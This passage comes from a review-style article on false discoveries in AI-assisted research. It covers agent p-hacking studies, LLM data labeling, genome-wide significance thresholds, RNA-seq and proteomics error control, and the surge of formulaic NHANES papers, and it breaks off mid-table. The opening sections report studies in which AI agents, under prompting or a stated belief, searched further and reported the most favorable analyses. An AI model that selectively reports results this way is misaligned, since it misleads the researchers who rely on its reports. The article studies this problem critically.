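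Samuel Asher and colleagues also found agents fairly resistant to mild pressure across 640 sessions in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026). According to Miao and colleagues, explicit prompting could get the agents to inflate their estimates, but suggesting a direction had only modest effects.

Differences in design may explain why a stated belief mattered more in Miao and colleagues' experiment than in Alizadeh and colleagues'. Miao and colleagues restated the agent's perspective before every round, required 100 analyses and told the agent that different control variables could change the sign of the result. The agent then had to pick one analysis. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief only once, at the start, and used the average of all the analyses in a run as the outcome. If an agent ran 50 analyses and reported the most favorable one, that average would not change. Miao and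 colleagues also compared two opposed beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none.

Beliefs had almost no effect on the agents' first analyses in one study or on their average estimates in the other. The bias appeared when agents searched further and when they chose what to report. The studies also used different models, which may explain part of their disagreement.

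Neither immigration study can show which agents were right, because nobody knows the true effect. Allen and Peterson therefore simulated data on hospital mergers with a known effect on prices and gave the data to 14 language models. The models most likely to reach the correct conclusion under neutral wording were often the ones whose answers shifted most when the prompt hinted at a desired result, so choosing a more accurate model may not make an analysis less sensitive to such hints.

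### When a model also labels the data

Many studies use language models to turn text into data, for example by labeling the political position of each sentence in a party manifesto. Researchers have to choose a model and a prompt before the statistical analysis begins, which adds to the number of possible analyses. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models and several prompts to repeat 37 labeling tasks from published social science. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the resulting 13 million labels and compared the conclusions with those based on human labels.

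The most capable models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models did so for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Errors were most likely when the p-value was close to 0.05. The wording of the prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in the risk of error, so careful prompt writing offers little protection against accidental errors.

Deliberate manipulation was easy. For 94% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. Choosing the right combination could also hide 98% of the real effects and reverse the direction of 68%. A search this wide would produce many false positives even with perfect labels, since 56 independent tests at the 0.05 level would give at least one false positive 94% of the time. "No effect" here means that the result based on human labels was not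 significant, so some of the supposed false positives may be real effects that those labels missed.

Using 100 human labels alone kept the false positive rate at about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when human and model labels were combined without a correction. Statistical corrections can bring the rate down to its nominal level, but they increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers preregister the model and prompt and report every combination they tried. Thomas and colleagues propose preregistering for the next model, which goes further because researchers can't try out a model that doesn't exist yet.

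### Keeping a complete log

Agents can easily record every analysis they run, which human researchers rarely do, but the logs of hundreds of runs are hard to read. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that extracts the choices from agents' code and reports and groups the alternatives. It also flags "silent decisions", which appear in the code but not in the written report. A person decides unclear cases and can trace each choice back to the code.

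A log is complete only if it covers every session. A researcher who deletes an unfavorable session and starts again leaves a log that looks complete, so someone else should keep the log.

Running the agent on null data can provide a valid p-value, which even a complete log of its analyses cannot. At $1.68 each, 99 such runs would cost about $166. But creating the null data by freely shuffling immigration figures may break the exchangeability that a valid p-value requires, because a country with many immigrants in one survey usually has many in the next.

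### Reporting many analyses

Another response is multiverse reporting, which presents the results of all reasonable analyses instead of one. For immigration, it would show that the data do not establish even the direction of the effect. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) warns that it is often unclear what to conclude from such an analysis, and that automating it could lose much of the nuance.

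The result also depends on which choices someone thought to vary. Balaji and colleagues argue that a fixed list of choices can understate uncertainty. They cite a case in which about a third of 1,120 choices recovered from agents' analyses were not on the list.

Multiverse reporting does not help when the researcher selected the hypothesis instead of the analysis. Uri Simonsohn made this point in a 2016 post on the blog Data Colada, *P-hacked Hypotheses Are Deceivingly Robust*. Suppose a drug has no effect, but the women who took it happened to recover faster. An agent that tries many subgroups will find this pattern, and most reasonable analyses of the women will confirm it. The claim will have an unremarkable m-value because the reference set contains only analyses of women.

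### Searching for failures first

Fa and Culjak propose a falsification-first standard, under which every claim that agents derive from existing data should come with the results of a serious attempt to refute it. Journals would require a package of code that reviewers can run, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to break the main claim. The claim would remain a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. They argue that researchers used to skip such checks because of the time involved, and that agents remove this excuse.

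In a demonstration of how easily agents can produce conflicting results, two agents analyzed the same US health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other had to find no association. Both succeeded. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nanomoles per liter of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second reported that scores were 0.005 points higher for the same difference in vitamin D (p = 0.855).

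These results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's 95% confidence interval, on the same scale, runs from −0.050 to 0.060 and includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect an effect that small.

An agent whose task is to refute a claim can make a true claim fail by choosing weak tests. If a claim must pass ten independent checks, each with 80% power, a true claim will pass all ten only 11% of the time. A search for failures therefore needs the same discipline as a search for effects. Researchers should fix the checks in advance, make sure each has enough power, and state which results would count against the claim.

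## What high-throughput biology learned about error control

Biologists have used machines to test thousands of hypotheses at once since the 1990s. They later checked many of the results with far more data, so their record shows which forms of error control worked. For a long period, researchers also tested a few plausible ideas in small samples and were mostly wrong.

### Plausible genes that had no effect

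When reading DNA was expensive, geneticists tested only a few variants, in genes that seemed likely to matter. For depression, an obvious candidate was SLC6A4, which codes for the protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013 a search for genetic association studies of depression returned more than 1,500 articles. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes and pooled the results for 26, of which seven had a p-value below 0.05.

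In 2019 geneticists retested the 18 most-studied candidate genes for depression in preregistered analyses of data on 621,214 people. For 16 of the genes, most earlier studies had examined the same variant. Only one of about 120 tests of these variants passed the significance threshold of 0.003, and chance alone would produce 0.4 on average. None of the 512 tests for interactions with trauma or poverty passed. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. DRD2 had a strong association in one dataset but not in the other.

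The 2019 team simulated data in which half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records were random, because defenders of the candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. Even with that much error, the team would almost certainly have detected effects of the size that the small studies could detect.

The small studies had very little power. In a review of 103 gene-environment interaction studies, the median sample was 345 people. The strongest association from a later genome-wide search raises the odds of depression by about 4%, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 34,100 people. With 345 people, the power is about 6%, so a significant result is almost as likely when the variant has no effect. Selective publication hid this problem. In the review, 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate earlier ones.

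An AI system that ranks hypotheses by their fit with the literature would probably have placed these genes near the top, because they had a mechanism, a drug connection and hundreds of supportive papers. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, still describes such interactions as often biologically plausible. But it describes a large, reproducible interaction involving any single common variant as unlikely, because depression involves many variants with very small effects.

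### A threshold for the whole genome

Genome-wide association studies replaced the guessing with a complete search. A chip reads hundreds of thousands of common variants in each person, and researchers test each one for association with the disease. A variant counts as a discovery if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸, the Bonferroni threshold for a million tests at the 5% level.

*Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* (Dudbridge and Gusnanto, 2008) traces the figure of one million tests to an early calculation that assumed 100,000 genes, five variants in each, and a one-sided test for each of a variant's two forms. Humans turned out to have far fewer genes, but later estimates gave almost the same threshold. Tests of neighboring variants are correlated because people tend to inherit those variants together. After studying ten regions of the genome in detail,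 the International HapMap Consortium estimated that the tests amount to about 150 independent tests per 500,000 letters of DNA, or 900,000 for the whole genome. This gives a threshold of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸.

Dudbridge and Gusnanto estimated the threshold from null data instead. They took the DNA records of 2,989 people from two control groups, labeled a random half as patients and tested about 359,000 variants. Over 10,000 repetitions, the smallest p-value was below 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ in 5% of runs. They extrapolated to a chip that reads every variant, which lowered the threshold to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

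They extrapolated because they believe the threshold should reflect the whole genome, not just the variants a study tests. If someone picks one variant at random and gets a p-value of 0.05, there is only one test and nothing to correct for. Yet the association is almost certainly false, because very few variants affect any given disease. The same applies when an agent tests only one of the millions of hypotheses it could have written.

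Another way to set the threshold is to start from the base rate. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium assumed ten disease genes among a million independent regions, with 50% power to detect each. To get ten true discoveries for every false one, it needed a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Searching a larger set of hypotheses requires a stricter threshold. The 2026 study *Genealogy-based trait association with LOCATER boosts power at loci with allelic heterogeneity* included many rare variants, and its null simulations gave a threshold of 7.17 × 10⁻⁹, about seven times as strict as the usual one.

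### Counting correlated variants as one discovery

A genetic variant that affects a disease makes correlated variants nearby look associated with the disease too. Counting each of them separately would inflate the number of discoveries, as counting near-duplicate hypotheses would. Geneticists therefore group correlated variants into a locus, a stretch of DNA that counts as one discovery.

In *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021) started with the variant that had the smallest p-value and grouped it with every variant within a million base pairs whose squared correlation with it was above 0.1. They repeated this with the remaining variants, then applied Benjamini–Hochberg to the smallest p-value in each group to control the false discovery rate (FDR). The Benjamini–Hochberg theorem doesn't cover p-values selected this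 way, so they checked the procedure with simulated traits based on real genetic data.

| Rule | Height, 133,653 people: true loci | Height: false loci | HDL cholesterol, 19,840 people: true loci | HDL: false loci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p below 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 181 | 1.6 | 9.5 | 0.28 |
| p below 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 223 | 4.9 | 12 | 0.89 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 301 | 22 | 12 | 0.70 |

For height, Benjamini–Hochberg found two thirds more true loci than the strict threshold. Across the five traits that Chen and colleagues simulated, its FDR was between 3.1% and 7.9% at a target of 5%. Part of the excess over 5% came from a strict definition of a true locus. The procedure controlled the FDR poorly at targets of 1% and 3%. Chen and colleagues recommend the strict threshold when each follow-up is expensive, as with animal experiments, and a looser rule when a few extra errors do little harm.

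Researchers could also group AI-generated hypotheses, but someone would have to judge whether two free-form hypotheses make the same claim, whereas geneticists can measure the correlation between any two variants from DNA data alone.

### Replication as a condition of publication

Geneticists also came to expect replication in a second, independent sample. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* describes replication as a common criterion for reviewers, but predicts that genome-wide results will be very difficult to replicate even in well-designed studies.

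The prediction proved too pessimistic. Marigorta and Navarro (2013), in *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants*, collected 181 attempts to replicate disease associations among people of European ancestry, of which 155 succeeded. Of the 168 attempts whose statistical power they could calculate, about 149 should have succeeded if every original association were real, and 147 did. Researchers may have left some failures unreported, which would inflate the success rate.

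O’Sullivan and Ioannidis (2021), in *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals*, set a stricter standard. They required 6,289 variants that had passed the significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ in earlier studies to pass it again in UK Biobank data, with an effect in the same direction. Overall, 85% did, but the rate was 95% for measured traits such as blood pressure and only 58% for yes-or-no diagnoses such as asthma. Failures can reflect low power or inaccurate medical records, so the 42% failure rate for diagnoses is not an estimate of the share of false discoveries. These percentages seem to count correlated variants separately.

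In 2005, Ioannidis imagined a search through 100,000 genetic variants. Lowering the significance threshold in that search from 0.05 to 5 × 10⁻⁸ cuts the expected number of false associations from about 5,000 to 0.005. A small study would have missed nearly all the weak effects at the lower threshold, so geneticists pooled data from hundreds of thousands of people to regain statistical power.

### Microarrays and the empirical null

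A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in one sample. Biologists who use microarrays to compare patients with healthy people usually want a list of leads and can accept some errors, so controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) suited them better than the Bonferroni correction. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) describes thousands of simultaneous tests as "not at all what the classical theory had in mind".

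With so many similar tests, researchers can check whether their p-values are valid. They convert each result to a z-value, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 if the null hypothesis is true. When most genes have no effect, the middle of the histogram of z-values should match that curve. In *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing: The Choice of a Null Hypothesis*, Efron (2004) found a mismatch in 444 tests from a study of drug mutations. He proposed fitting a curve to the middle of the histogram, called the empirical null, and using it in place of the standard normal curve.

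The next table shows three examples. The breast cancer figures come from *A generalized Fourier approach to estimating the null parameters* (2009) and the HIV figures from *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007). The last column is the share of true nulls that would have a p-value below 0.05 under the standard curve if the fitted curve is correct.

| Data | Fitted mean | Fitted standard deviation | True nulls with p below 0.05 |
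|---|---|---|---|
| Drug mutations | −0.35 | 1.20 | 12% |
| Breast cancer | 0.02 | 1.58 | 21% |
| HIV | −0.01 | 0.75 | 0.9% |

For the HIV data, the standard curve is too wide, so tests based on it miss real effects. For the other two data sets it is too narrow, and the error grows in the tails, where the cutoffs for multiple-testing procedures fall. In the drug mutation data, a true null has a z-value below −3.5 nearly 19 times as often as the standard curve predicts.

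The test's assumptions may be wrong, or an unrecorded factor such as the patients' age may affect many genes. The empirical null accounts for these problems without identifying them. *Bagged Empirical Null p-values* (2017) points out that using it in effect tests a "blurry" null hypothesis, which allows uninteresting genes to differ slightly between the groups. The method assumes that the middle of the histogram contains almost no real effects.

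A small change in the null curve can change the number of discoveries a lot. *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023) analyzed a protein dataset using two estimates of the spread, which gave slightly different curves. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gave 102 discoveries with one curve and 144 with the other, and neither curve fitted well. The methods that gave well-behaved p-values estimated the null from negative controls, which are measurements known in advance to have no effect.

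An agent can use an empirical null when it applies one test to 5,000 genes, but not when it runs 40 different analyses of 40 different questions, because those results have no common null distribution to estimate.

### Popular software that finds differences in shuffled data

Biologists now usually measure gene activity by RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA molecules from each gene. Most analyses use one of two programs, DESeq2 or edgeR. Both model the counts with a negative binomial distribution, which allows them to work with as few as two or three samples per group.

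Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, tested DESeq2 and edgeR on much larger samples. One dataset had 51 tumor samples taken before immunotherapy and 58 taken during it. At an FDR target of 5%, DESeq2 found 144 genes whose activity differed and edgeR found 319, but only 36 genes were on both lists. Li and colleagues then shuffled the "before" and "during" labels 1,000 times. DESeq2 found more genes in the shuffled data than in the real data 85% of the time, and edgeR did so 79% of the time. Of the 319 genes that edgeR originally reported, 194 were also reported in at least half of the shuffled datasets.

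The false discoveries looked convincing. Genes with larger apparent differences were more likely to turn up in the shuffled data, and the false discoveries included a disproportionate number of immune genes, as one might expect from a real effect of immunotherapy. A language model could easily write a persuasive explanation for this list. The false discoveries seem to have come from outliers, a few samples with extreme counts that the negative binomial distribution does not allow for.

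Li and colleagues recommended the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which uses only the order of the measurements. In a second experiment, where some genes really differed, it was the only one of six methods that consistently controlled the FDR. However, it cannot adjust for confounders such as age, and at a target FDR of 1% it has almost no power with fewer than eight samples per group.

Hejblum, Ba and colleagues (2024) showed in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations* that this comparison was unfair. Li and colleagues had created the null genes by shuffling the genes' counts among samples. Most of the programs then rescaled each sample by its total count, so a count that had moved into a sample with a low total became artificially large. As a result, the supposedly null genes differed between the groups. The Wilcoxon test had received the data without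 rescaling, and it also exceeded its target when the data were rescaled in the same way. When Hejblum and colleagues rescaled the data before shuffling, the Wilcoxon test and three of the other methods controlled the FDR.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"*, accepted that the comparison had been biased, though they still prefer the Wilcoxon test. The first experiment does not have this flaw, because it shuffled the labels of whole samples. Tests of an agent on null data can go wrong in the same way. A small mistake in removing the effect can introduce a new effect, and if the agent finds it, that finding is wrongly counted as a false discovery.

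*Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods* (Yang, Zhang and Chen, 2024) proposed a simpler fix, replacing each gene's most extreme counts with a lower cutoff value. Setting the cutoff at the 93rd percentile reduced the number of genes identified in the shuffled data by 99.8% for edgeR and 98.2% for DESeq2. Ge and colleagues replied that this did not bring the FDR under control in their own simulations, which had no outliers, so outliers may not fully explain the false positives.

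AI agents are likely to inherit the problem. *Tool choice matters*, a 2026 comparison, still lists both programs among the most widely used, so code that calls them is common in language models' training data. Shuffling the sample labels a few hundred times takes little effort and would reveal the error before anyone follows up on the genes.

### Two mistakes with single-cell data

Newer instruments measure gene activity in thousands of individual cells. Researchers often use a clustering program to sort the cells into groups, then test which genes differ in activity between the groups. The program forms the groups from differences in gene activity, so this procedure uses the same data twice.

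The error can be large. For example, the activity of one gene might be normally distributed across 100 cells of a single type. If the program puts the 50 cells with the highest activity in one group and the rest in the other, the two averages will typically differ by about 13 standard errors. The p-value is below 10⁻²⁰, although there is only one type of cell. Clustering on many genes spreads the effect among them but doesn't remove it, and correcting for the number of genes doesn't help.

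After splitting the cells into two halves, researchers still need to assign group labels in the second half. If they base those labels on the activity of the same genes they want to test, the problem returns. They can instead split the counts, randomly assigning each RNA molecule to one of two datasets. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the two datasets are independent, so researchers can form groups with one and test genes with the other. If the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, some dependence remains. Researchers can also define the groups by a separate measurement, such as proteins on the cell surface.

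The other mistake is to treat cells from the same person as independent samples. Suppose a study compares five patients with five healthy people and measures 500 cells from each person. A test that treats the cells as independent has 2,500 observations per group, although each group has only five people. If the correlation between cells from the same person is just 0.01, the true standard error is about 2.4 times as large as the test assumes, and about 42% of true nulls have a p-value below 0.05. With a correlation of 0.1, about 78% do, and measuring more cells per person increases these percentages.

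Researchers usually correct this by adding up the counts for each person and comparing the ten totals, or by using a model that accounts for differences between people. Both methods reduce statistical power because the sample is now ten people instead of 5,000 cells.

A null experiment can also miss this mistake. *Benchmarking integration of single-cell differential expression* describes a test that randomly split each patient's normal lung cells into two groups, so no gene should differ between them. Some methods based on edgeR still reported too many genes. But because both groups came from the same patient, the test could not show whether software mistakes ordinary differences between people for an effect of disease. An agent's null-data run should therefore shuffle whole people rather than individual cells.

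### Planting peptides that are not there

Proteomics software usually estimates its own error rate by including decoy peptides in its search. To check those estimates, researchers add a second set of false peptides without marking them as false. These entrapment peptides come from a species that is not in the sample or from shuffling the sequences of real peptides, so any that the software reports are errors.

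Wen and colleagues found that many researchers misinterpret the number of entrapment peptides reported. Suppose there are as many entrapment peptides as original ones, and the software reports 990 original peptides and 10 entrapment peptides at a target of 1%. The 10 entrapment peptides are certainly false, and the software has probably also reported incorrect peptides from the original list. If false originals are as likely to pass as entrapment peptides, there could be about ten of those too. The error rate could then be about 2%, not the 1% obtained by counting only the entrapment peptides.

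With *N*ₑ entrapment discoveries, *N*ₒ original discoveries, and *r* entrapment peptides for every original one, the usual methods are:

| Method | Estimated share false | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | *N*ₑ / (*N*ₒ + *N*ₑ) | Only that software fails |
| Combined | *N*ₑ(1 + 1/*r*) / (*N*ₒ + *N*ₑ) | Only that software works, and often too cautious to do so |
| Sample | (*N*ₑ/*r*) / *N*ₒ | Neither |

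The sample method is invalid because it usually underestimates the error rate but can overestimate it. Wen and colleagues reviewed 17 published evaluations and found that only three used entrapment in a way that could support a claim of error control. Several others used the lower bound as proof that the software worked.

Wen and colleagues added a paired method that gives each original peptide its own shuffled partner. An entrapment discovery adds to the estimated errors among the originals only if it scores higher than its original, which makes the upper estimate less conservative. They tested the method on a known mixture of 18 proteins, and its error estimate closely matched one based on castor bean peptides, a second set of known errors.

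They then audited two classes of software. In data-dependent acquisition, the instrument selects peptides one at a time and records a spectrum for each. The well-established programs for this method generally seemed to control the FDR. In data-independent acquisition, the instrument breaks up all the peptides in a range of masses together, so each spectrum mixes many of them. None of the three programs for this method controlled the FDR consistently. The table shows the number of each verdict at a 1% FDR target, counting each dataset once per program.

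| Program | Peptides: controlled / inconclusive / failed | Proteins: controlled / inconclusive / failed |
|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | 1 / 8 / 1 | 0 / 3 / 7 |
| Spectronaut | 0 / 9 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 10 |
| EncyclopeDIA | 1 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 4 |

"Inconclusive" means the lower bound was below the target and the upper estimate was above it. Both peptide failures came from single-cell data, where the estimated error rate was 2.3% to 4.7% for DIA-NN and 3.8% to 7.6% for Spectronaut. A cutoff strict enough to bring DIA-NN's estimated error rate down to 1% would have shortened its peptide list by about a third.

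Critics object that using shuffled peptides to check software that relies on shuffled decoys is circular. This is some reason to doubt the check when the software passes, but not when it fails, because the lower bound requires only that the entrapment peptides be absent from the sample.

Wen and colleagues also warn that comparing programs by their number of discoveries unfairly favors those with poor error control. Ranking AI research systems by the number of findings they report would create the same problem.

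An entrapment audit could work for such systems. Suppose a laboratory mixes 100 hypotheses known to be false with 200 new ones, and the agent endorses four of the planted hypotheses and 36 of the new ones. At least 10% of the 40 endorsed hypotheses are false, and the combined estimate is 30%. That estimate is cautious only if the agent is at least as likely to endorse a planted hypothesis as a false new one. If the agent wrote the new hypotheses itself and is more likely to endorse them for that reason, the true proportion could be higher.

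### Where the comparison with genetics breaks down

Geneticists could estimate how many independent tests the genome allows, but nobody can count the claims a language model might write about depression. Restricting the claims to a fixed form makes them countable. For example, 20,000 genes make about 200 million pairs, so a Bonferroni threshold for "these two genes interact" is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the agent may also choose among ten groups of patients, the threshold falls to 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹. With free wording, there is no total number of tests to use in the correction. A laboratory can still control the FDR, but only among the hypotheses it tests.

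The null hypothesis in a genome-wide study also has the same form for every variant. Randomly shuffling the disease labels among patients removes every association with the disease at once, so one simulation calibrates the whole search. Free-form hypotheses about mechanisms may each need a separate null, a separate control and a separate expert to judge whether the control is fair.

Replication took little work because one new group of people could test every earlier discovery at once. O'Sullivan and Ioannidis checked 6,289 variants without collecting any new samples. By contrast, ten hypotheses about how bacteria exchange DNA might need ten different experiments, some of which could take months.

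Geneticists also made their discoveries more reliable by claiming less. A genome-wide association identifies a stretch of DNA, but usually not the variant responsible or how it works. Marigorta and Navarro found that only 7 of 73 attempts to replicate associations in African Americans succeeded, although the attempts had an average power of 59%. This may be because many of the variants were only markers for a nearby causal variant, and the link between marker and cause differs between populations. The candidate-gene researchers had started with a mechanism, as AI systems often do. AI systems would be more reliable if they first searched a fixed set of simple associations, confirmed the discoveries in a second sample, and treated any explanation they then proposed as a new hypothesis that needs its own experiment.

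## What AI research systems and the published literature show in practice

Outside genetics, readers of published discoveries seldom know how many hypotheses the researchers or their software tried first. The effects of this missing number are visible in papers that report associations found by searching public datasets and in results announced by developers of AI research systems.

### A surge of papers from one health survey

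The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, or NHANES, collects interview, physical examination and laboratory data from about 10,000 Americans every two years. A recent release has more than 700 variables, and free software loads them directly into analysis programs, so a few lines of code can pair any variable with any disease.

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched two databases of scientific papers for titles that contained "NHANES", either "association" or "correlation", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". They kept the studies that linked a single predictor to a health condition, which left 341 papers in 147 journals. About four such papers a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to October 9.

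Many of the papers used only part of the available data without explaining why. Of 14 papers on an index of inflammation, ten left out years they could have included. Two of these tested whether the index was associated with diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had the relevant data from 1999 onward. An analyst can choose the first and last of the ten two-year surveys between 1999 and 2018 in 55 ways, and can also limit the analysis to one age group or sex.

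### Why 13 of 28 associations survived

Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers that each reported a significant association. Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction as if one team had tested all 28 hypotheses, and 13 remained significant at the 5% level. Two of the papers studied physical activity, and after the correction the result with a p-value below 0.001 was still significant but the one with a p-value of 0.032 was not.

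This result depends on the choice of correction. The largest of the 28 p-values was 0.044, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at level 0.05 would have kept every association, as it does for any list in which all p-values are below 0.05. The 15 associations failed because the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction is stricter by a factor of 3.9 for a list of this length.

A larger problem is that 28 is the number of published associations, not the number of tests. If researchers had tested 700 variables and none was related to depression, about 35 would have reached the 0.05 level by chance, more than the 28 published. If the 28 were the only significant results among 700 tests, Benjamini–Hochberg would keep at most 12 of them. Suchak and colleagues used 28 because many NHANES variables have no plausible link to depression and because they saw no way to determine the true number of hypotheses.

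The p-values suggest a mixture of real and false associations. Thirteen lie between 0.02 and 0.044, but only about four would fall there on average if all 28 associations were real and each study had 80% power. Another 12 are below 0.001, and 700 tests of true null hypotheses would produce fewer than one p-value that small on average. Those 12 associations are probably not due to chance, but a survey that examines each person once cannot show whether, for example, inactivity leads to depression or the reverse.

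### The same pattern in other datasets

Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, counted papers that mentioned any of 36 health and biomedical datasets. They fitted a forecasting model to the counts from 2014 to 2022 and compared its predictions with later counts. In 2025, the counts for nine datasets, including NHANES, UK Biobank and the US database of reported drug side effects, were above the 95% range of the forecast. Together these nine accounted for 23,005 papers that year, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than the forecast. Genomics papers, which served as a comparison, increased by a factor of only 1.4.

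Titles also became more uniform. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US public health database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69% in three years.

Both teams suspect that AI tools and paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts, are behind much of the growth, but neither measured how the papers were written. The number of NHANES papers had already jumped from about four a year to 33 in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that November, so something else must have started the increase. Spick and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish paper mills from individuals using language models, and that some growth has good causes, such as new data from UK Biobank. The extra papers also aren't necessarily wrong, so the counts are better evidence of a large increase in tests of simple associations than of how many of those associations are false.

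### New rules at the journals

*Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that the publishers PLOS and Frontiers announced they would no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone. Authors now have to add experiments or other data. PLOS One's rejection rate for such papers rose from 40% to 94%. Ide and Nakayama worry that rules this strict could shut out useful exploratory work, and point to Japanese studies whose data outside researchers can access through collaboration or approved proposals.

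Requiring support from other data is a form of replication, which guards against chance findings better than against confounding. If an association is a coincidence, an independent sample has a 2.5% chance of showing it again in the same direction at the usual two-sided 5% significance level.

*More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) lists other measures researchers have proposed, including preregistration, analysis of full datasets and correction for false discoveries. Correction within each paper would achieve little here, because a typical paper reports one association. A more useful proposal is for data providers to give every project an identifier that authors must publish. The provider would then know how many projects had used the data, although a single project can still run thousands of tests.

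UK Biobank already uses such identifiers, yet it is among the nine datasets with unusual growth. Spick and colleagues explain that many of those papers use openly available results of genetic studies, which require no application. They also suggest, more radically, that journals treat any simple association in an open dataset as already available online and therefore not worth a paper. Byrne and Stender expect authors who exhaust one dataset to move on to the next.

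### Success rates of AI research systems

Developers of AI research systems tend to announce individual successes. To work out a success rate from these, a reader needs to know how many hypotheses the system generated, how many were tested and who chose which ones to test.

In the leukemia study with Google's AI co-scientist, specialists chose a handful of the suggested drugs for laboratory tests, and several inhibited tumor cells. That is too few drugs to estimate the long-run success rate with any precision. For example, three successes in five tests would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The result also reflects both the system's suggestions and the specialists' choices among them. The co-scientist's hypothesis about bacterial DNA and viral tails matched a finding that collaborating scientists had made but not yet published. This is good evidence that the system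 can reach a correct answer, but the scientists had picked a question that they knew had an answer.

Robin's best-known result is ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug that it proposed for dry macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. In laboratory tests by human scientists, the drug helped retinal cells clear away debris. A success rate for Robin would have to include every compound it proposed that scientists then tested, for this disease and any others.

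Kosmos's developers asked independent scientists to check statements from its reports, and the scientists judged about 79% of them accurate. For statements that interpreted or combined results, the figure was about 58%. Neither figure measures the share of Kosmos's discoveries that are true, because a report can accurately describe a correlation that is only a coincidence.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had discovered a new enzyme system. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search through 1.9 billion protein clusters for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that in 21 hours the agents collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, identified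 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20. In one of the 20, the enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and a long array of repeated DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes the scientists' role in the discovery as "only high-level direction", but people carried out all the laboratory experiments.

The Express Tribune gives no outcome for the other 19 candidates. Even with those outcomes, a success rate would be hard to define, because the agents were looking for anything unusual instead of testing a stated effect. Anyone can check that the repeats exist by reading the DNA sequence, so that claim needs no p-value. That the three parts work together is a separate hypothesis. Yoon and colleagues found early support for it, because the repeats are highly active when the virus infects bacteria, but the system's function is unknown.

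Critics objected mainly to how Anthropic presented the result. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that the comparison with CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, angered some biologists. One of them argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange gene next to repeats is often the easy part. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme itself. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, still called the link between the enzyme and the repeats "genuinely intriguing".

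An Anthropic project from the previous month is easier to judge because it has a hit rate. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave Claude general instructions for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, without specifying where on the target. Outside companies helped test the designs. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports binders for 14 of 15 targets. When the two models designed for all the targets in one session, their hit rates were 26.7% and 22.6%.

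About three quarters of those designs therefore failed, but a laboratory may need only one binder per target. If each design had an independent 25% chance of working, ten designs would yield at least one binder 94% of the time. Such records, with failures included, could also serve as a calibration set for conformal selection.

### Checking three findings from Kosmos

*When AI Does Science* independently tested three hypotheses from Kosmos in radiation biology. One of them made separate claims about two genes, so the table has four rows.

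| Claim | Data | Observed result | Random genes or sets that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict how strongly cells activate p53 target genes after radiation | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses a group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% |
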